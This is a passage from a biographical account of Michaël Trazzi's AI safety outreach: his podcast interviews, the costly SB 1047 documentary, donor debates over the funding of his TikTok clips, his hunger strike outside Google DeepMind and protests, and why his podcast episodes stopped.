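The Wallner interview was unplanned. He and Trazzi had been talking every day about Sora, OpenAI's new video generator, so Trazzi recorded one of the conversations and then confronted his friend about AI risk. Wallner favoured open source and faster progress, and was not afraid of AI that improves itself. After an hour they swapped roles, and Trazzi had to explain his own views, including what he would do as chief executive of OpenAI. By the end, Wallner had changed his mind about one danger, that people could use AI to create software exploits that spread quickly.

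Evans, who led a new AI safety research group, discussed two of his recent papers. One tests language models on facts about themselves and their situation, and the other shows that they can combine facts scattered across their training data. Trazzi also spent almost ten minutes asking whether this research could speed up the development of more capable AI.

Trazzi did less well on transcripts, which he had included in the plan. Only the notes for Elmore and Hubinger link to transcripts. He promised that Perez's would soon be on the Alignment Forum.

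In the August update, Trazzi still expected to continue the plan. He intended to fly to San Francisco in September to meet people who worked full-time on AI safety, choose more papers to explain and record interviews in person. Any further donations would reimburse his travel and let him stay longer. The next gift to the project after the community round was Kidd's $4,000 for the documentary.

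## The documentary, the short clips and the end of regular episodes

Trazzi released the last entry in the audio feed, the interview with Owain Evans, on 23 August 2024. By April 2026 he had added nothing more, a gap of over a year and a half, far longer than the 102-day gaps of 2023. The feed never carried all of his interviews, so the gap alone does not prove that he stopped doing them. He was still interviewing people in autumn 2024, but for a film.

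Trazzi spent September and October filming a documentary about SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed that September. He had planned to make in-person interviews and paper walkthroughs instead.

### The SB 1047 documentary

Trazzi expected to finish the film in six weeks for $55,000. It took 27 weeks and $157,000, he wrote in *SB-1047 Documentary Post-mortem*. The 27 weeks seem to exclude filming, since they match the period from the end of October to the release on 5 May 2025. He later estimated that he had spent eight or nine months on the project.

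In November Trazzi went through the footage with one editor and made a 65-minute rough cut, which he showed on the 23rd at The Curve, an AI conference. He polled 21 people before and after the screening and reported that their understanding of the different positions on the bill rose by 1.4 points, but he didn't give the scale. Their earlier opinion of the bill was only weakly related to whether they would recommend the film. That was encouraging for a documentary on a divisive bill, though 21 people at an AI conference don't represent the general public well.

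Trazzi rushed the cut to meet the conference deadline, working with an editor he did not keep and in software he later dropped, so he had to redo much of the work. But he told Austin Chen, who had helped to fund the film, that the screening had been useful. He met people there who introduced him to large donors, and having a rough cut to show helped him hire more experienced staff.

Trazzi spent much of December looking for a new editor. In January he could not yet afford to hire anyone else, and the Los Angeles wildfires affected the editor he had found. Then more money came in, and he recruited a composer, an archival producer, two motion graphics designers and two editors. Seven people worked full-time in February, when most of the editing was done. Music, graphics and sound had to wait until March because they depend on a final edit. The film was ready in April, but Trazzi spent most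 of that month waiting for distributors. The *New York Times* and *Wired* were interested, but the film did not fit their publication policies, so he released it himself on YouTube and X. The finished film runs for 30 minutes, less than half the length of the rough cut (Trazzi, 2025, *Things I Learned Making The SB-1047 Documentary*).

Trazzi blamed the delay partly on having too little money and partly on getting more than he had asked for. The money came in stages, so both can be true. He started with the staff he could afford. When donors gave more, he hired more people for a more ambitious film, and some of the early work no longer fitted it.

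Trazzi raised about $143,000 for the film, which was about $14,000 less than he spent. Of the money raised, $119,000 came through the film's Manifund page, $20,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, and $4,000 from Ryan Kidd's regrant. His own pay was about 9% of the spending, also about $14,000, so if he covered the shortfall himself, he in effect worked unpaid.

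By the time of the post-mortem, the film had 20,000 views on YouTube and 100,000 on X. The YouTube viewers watched for 2,500 hours, an average of seven and a half minutes each. Trazzi's interviews with Joscha Bach and Robert Miles had each drawn 35,000 YouTube views. The film cost almost four times what he had wanted for a year of videos. He thought people did not expect to find a documentary on YouTube, and that he should have explained AI safety and regulation to newcomers at the start. Next time he would settle distribution first, and have the money and the team in place before starting. He estimated that having the team ready would have saved two months, and that working in the same place would have saved another month.

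View counts are a harsh measure of this film, because Trazzi also wanted to reach the people who write and debate AI bills. In November he believed many of them had seen the rough cut or would hear about it. He was also discussing a screening at the UK Parliament and had begun entering the film in festivals.

Later in 2025 Trazzi applied what he had learned to the budget of *Making God*, a feature documentary on AI risk that was raising money on Manifund. He put its total costs at $730,000 or more, and asked how the film would be distributed and what its original story was. He also questioned a $40,000 reserve for overruns, arguing that professional studios should agree a fixed price. His own film had cost nearly three times its budget, but the objection fits his view that the price and the team should be settled first.

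### Short clips

In August 2025 Trazzi asked Manifund donors for $40,000 to post one to three clips a day on TikTok and YouTube for 20 weeks. He had once asked for the same amount for 52 videos. Most of the clips came from other people's interviews with speakers such as OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. He later lowered the goal in *Grow an AI Safety TikTok Channel to Reach Tens of Millions* to $29,700 because he expected money from outside Manifund.

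Trazzi argued in *Why I'm Posting AI-Safety-Related Clips On TikTok* that most AI safety outreach was aimed at people who watch long YouTube videos and missed younger people who get their information from TikTok. But according to his own audience data, most viewers of his short videos were over 24, and many were over 34.

Trazzi had hoped the clips would get 325,000 views a week, or 500,000 at best. They got 2.6 million in the first two weeks, including 1.2 million for a single clip of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The next two weeks brought another 2.4 million. At his rate of $2,000 a week, a thousand views cost about $1.60. He had forecast $4, and estimated that TikTok advertising would cost $5 to $15.

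Nathan Metzger, commenting on the proposal, pointed out that some of the most popular clips hardly touched on AI safety and that none asked viewers to do anything. Trazzi replied that he mixed clips about safety with others that only showed AI was important, such as one of Altman on the privacy of ChatGPT conversations, which had 600,000 views. He said people drawn in by the general clips would then see more of the safety ones. He left out requests for action because viewers tend to leave when one appears, and TikTok then shows the video to fewer people. About one viewer in 200 had opened his profile, and the three videos pinned there had about 4,000 views. Most viewers therefore went no further, at least straight away, but Trazzi said that people who end up working on AI safety usually need to come across it several times first.

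Donors argued more about Trazzi's pay. Marcus Abramovitch, who gives out money on Manifund as a regrantor, doubted that posting a few clips a day was full-time work worth about $100,000 a year. Another commenter worked out that each clip would cost $100 to $300. Trazzi said he spent five or six hours a day searching podcasts for good moments and another two or three editing and uploading, and that he posted only the best clips.

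Abramovitch was not persuaded. He thought students, or people in poorer countries, could have the same effect for a quarter or a fifth of the money. He also objected to paying people in non-profit work as much as they could earn elsewhere. Trazzi conceded that a machine learning engineer's salary was a poor comparison, but said safety organisations already paid him this rate for video work. He argued that a cheaper replacement would have to be paid through months of low views and might never attract a large audience, and that few people know both AI and short-form editing.

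Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel *AI Species*, agreed with Trazzi. In his experience, a video that is 10% better than its rivals may get ten times the views. Chen gave a small amount. He thought people in effective altruism should be paid more and was happy to regard the grant as late payment for the documentary, but he doubted whether clips of existing interviews add much. The early numbers support Trazzi's view on reach, but they don't show whether a cheaper editor would have done as well. Nearly a quarter of the views over four weeks came from one clip, so luck may also have played a large part.

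The argument resumed when Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, ranked channels by viewing minutes per dollar. He adjusted the minutes for the quality of the audience, how well the videos conveyed their message, and how much he agreed with it. Good channels usually scored 150 to 300, while Trazzi's clips scored 18, near the bottom. Trazzi replied that he had spent $8,000, not $24,000, and that the ranking undercounted his viewing time by a factor of ten. His corrections raised the score to 389 without changing the quality ratings.

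He disputed those ratings too. Abramovitch had rated the audience of Trazzi's YouTube channel at a sixtieth of Robert Miles's, but the channel's second most popular video was an interview with Miles. Trazzi also found it odd to rate *The Cognitive Revolution* so much higher than his own show when it had republished his interview with Evans.

In a longer reply, *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, Trazzi (2025) proposed counting how many viewers act on what they see. His example was a video by the channel Siliconversations, which led to more than 2,000 emails to politicians from at most 80,000 views. His own clips would do badly on this measure, since he doesn't ask viewers to do anything in them. He acknowledged that the measure could miss slower effects, because a video may be the first step towards a career change that takes years.

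### The hunger strike and the protests

Trazzi began his next project before the fourth week of funded clips was over. On 1 September 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter started a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and days later Trazzi started one outside Google DeepMind in London, as The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported. Trazzi called the race to build more powerful AI an emergency in his opening statement, which Remmelt (2025) reposted in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*. Trazzi's main demand was that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, agree to pause development if the other leading companies did the same.

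On 8 January 2026, Trazzi released a 22-minute film about the protest, which he announced in *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race* (2026). It cost about $13,500, mostly for editing, and donors covered $4,500 of that. In *Funding gap to pay for a video editor and scriptwriter*, he reported 87,000 views and 2,600 hours of viewing, an average of less than two minutes per view. The SB 1047 film had a similar number of hours on YouTube but cost more than eleven times as much.

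Trazzi thought the film's main result was a remark Hassabis made about two weeks after its release, that he would pause if everyone else did. Friends at DeepMind had sent Trazzi comments on the film. He took this to mean that people there had watched it, and that it had either put pressure on Hassabis or led a journalist to ask him the question. This interpretation rests mostly on timing. Stop The AI Race, the protest group Trazzi helps to organise, says Hassabis made the remark at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar one. Interviewers at Davos could have raised the idea of a pause with both men without having seen the film.

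Since then Trazzi has been organising protests in San Francisco. In March 2026 protesters marched on Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, and Futurism quoted him calling it the biggest AI safety protest in US history. The organisers had expected about 140 people. A "Stop the AI Race" rally on 17 September drew about two dozen, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026).

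### Why the episodes stopped

Trazzi closed the 52-video project between May 2025, when the documentary was released, and that August, when he requested money for the clips. In his final report on it, he wrote only "closing project", so his reasons have to be inferred from what he did and what he wrote about his other work.

The documentary is the obvious reason for the first eight months without new episodes. Trazzi started it within weeks of the Evans interview and finished it the following May, but the podcast feed stayed inactive afterwards.

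Money probably mattered more after that. The podcast had raised about $10,000 of the $40,000 he wanted, while donors on the same website gave the documentary $119,000. A lack of funds did not force Trazzi to stop, since he had run the show on very little for years, but he had become less willing to work that way. When he defended his pay for the clips, he said that underpaying himself on the documentary had taught him that long projects require a proper salary. Patreon brought the podcast about $100 a month, far less than that.

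Trazzi came closest to explaining a change of direction in his reply to Abramovitch's ranking. He had been trying to post one TikTok a day and ran out of his own footage, so he began cutting up other people's interviews. He said these clips reached far more people than his earlier short videos, "so I transitioned to doing that". The gap with the podcast was even wider, since most episodes had 500 to 1,000 plays and a good clip could have 100,000 views.

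By Trazzi's figures, viewers watched an average of 12% of his most popular podcasts. For a two-hour interview, that is about 14 minutes, nearly twice as long as the average YouTube viewer watched the documentary. In the same reply, he wrote that technical podcasts, including *The Inside View*, help people who already work in the field, while short clips introduce newcomers to it.

The documentary probably interrupted the show, and better pay and much larger audiences elsewhere probably then gave Trazzi little reason to restart it. He may not have made a firm decision to end it. In September 2025, a year after the last episode, he still listed *The Inside View* among podcasts that interview people with new ideas about AI safety.
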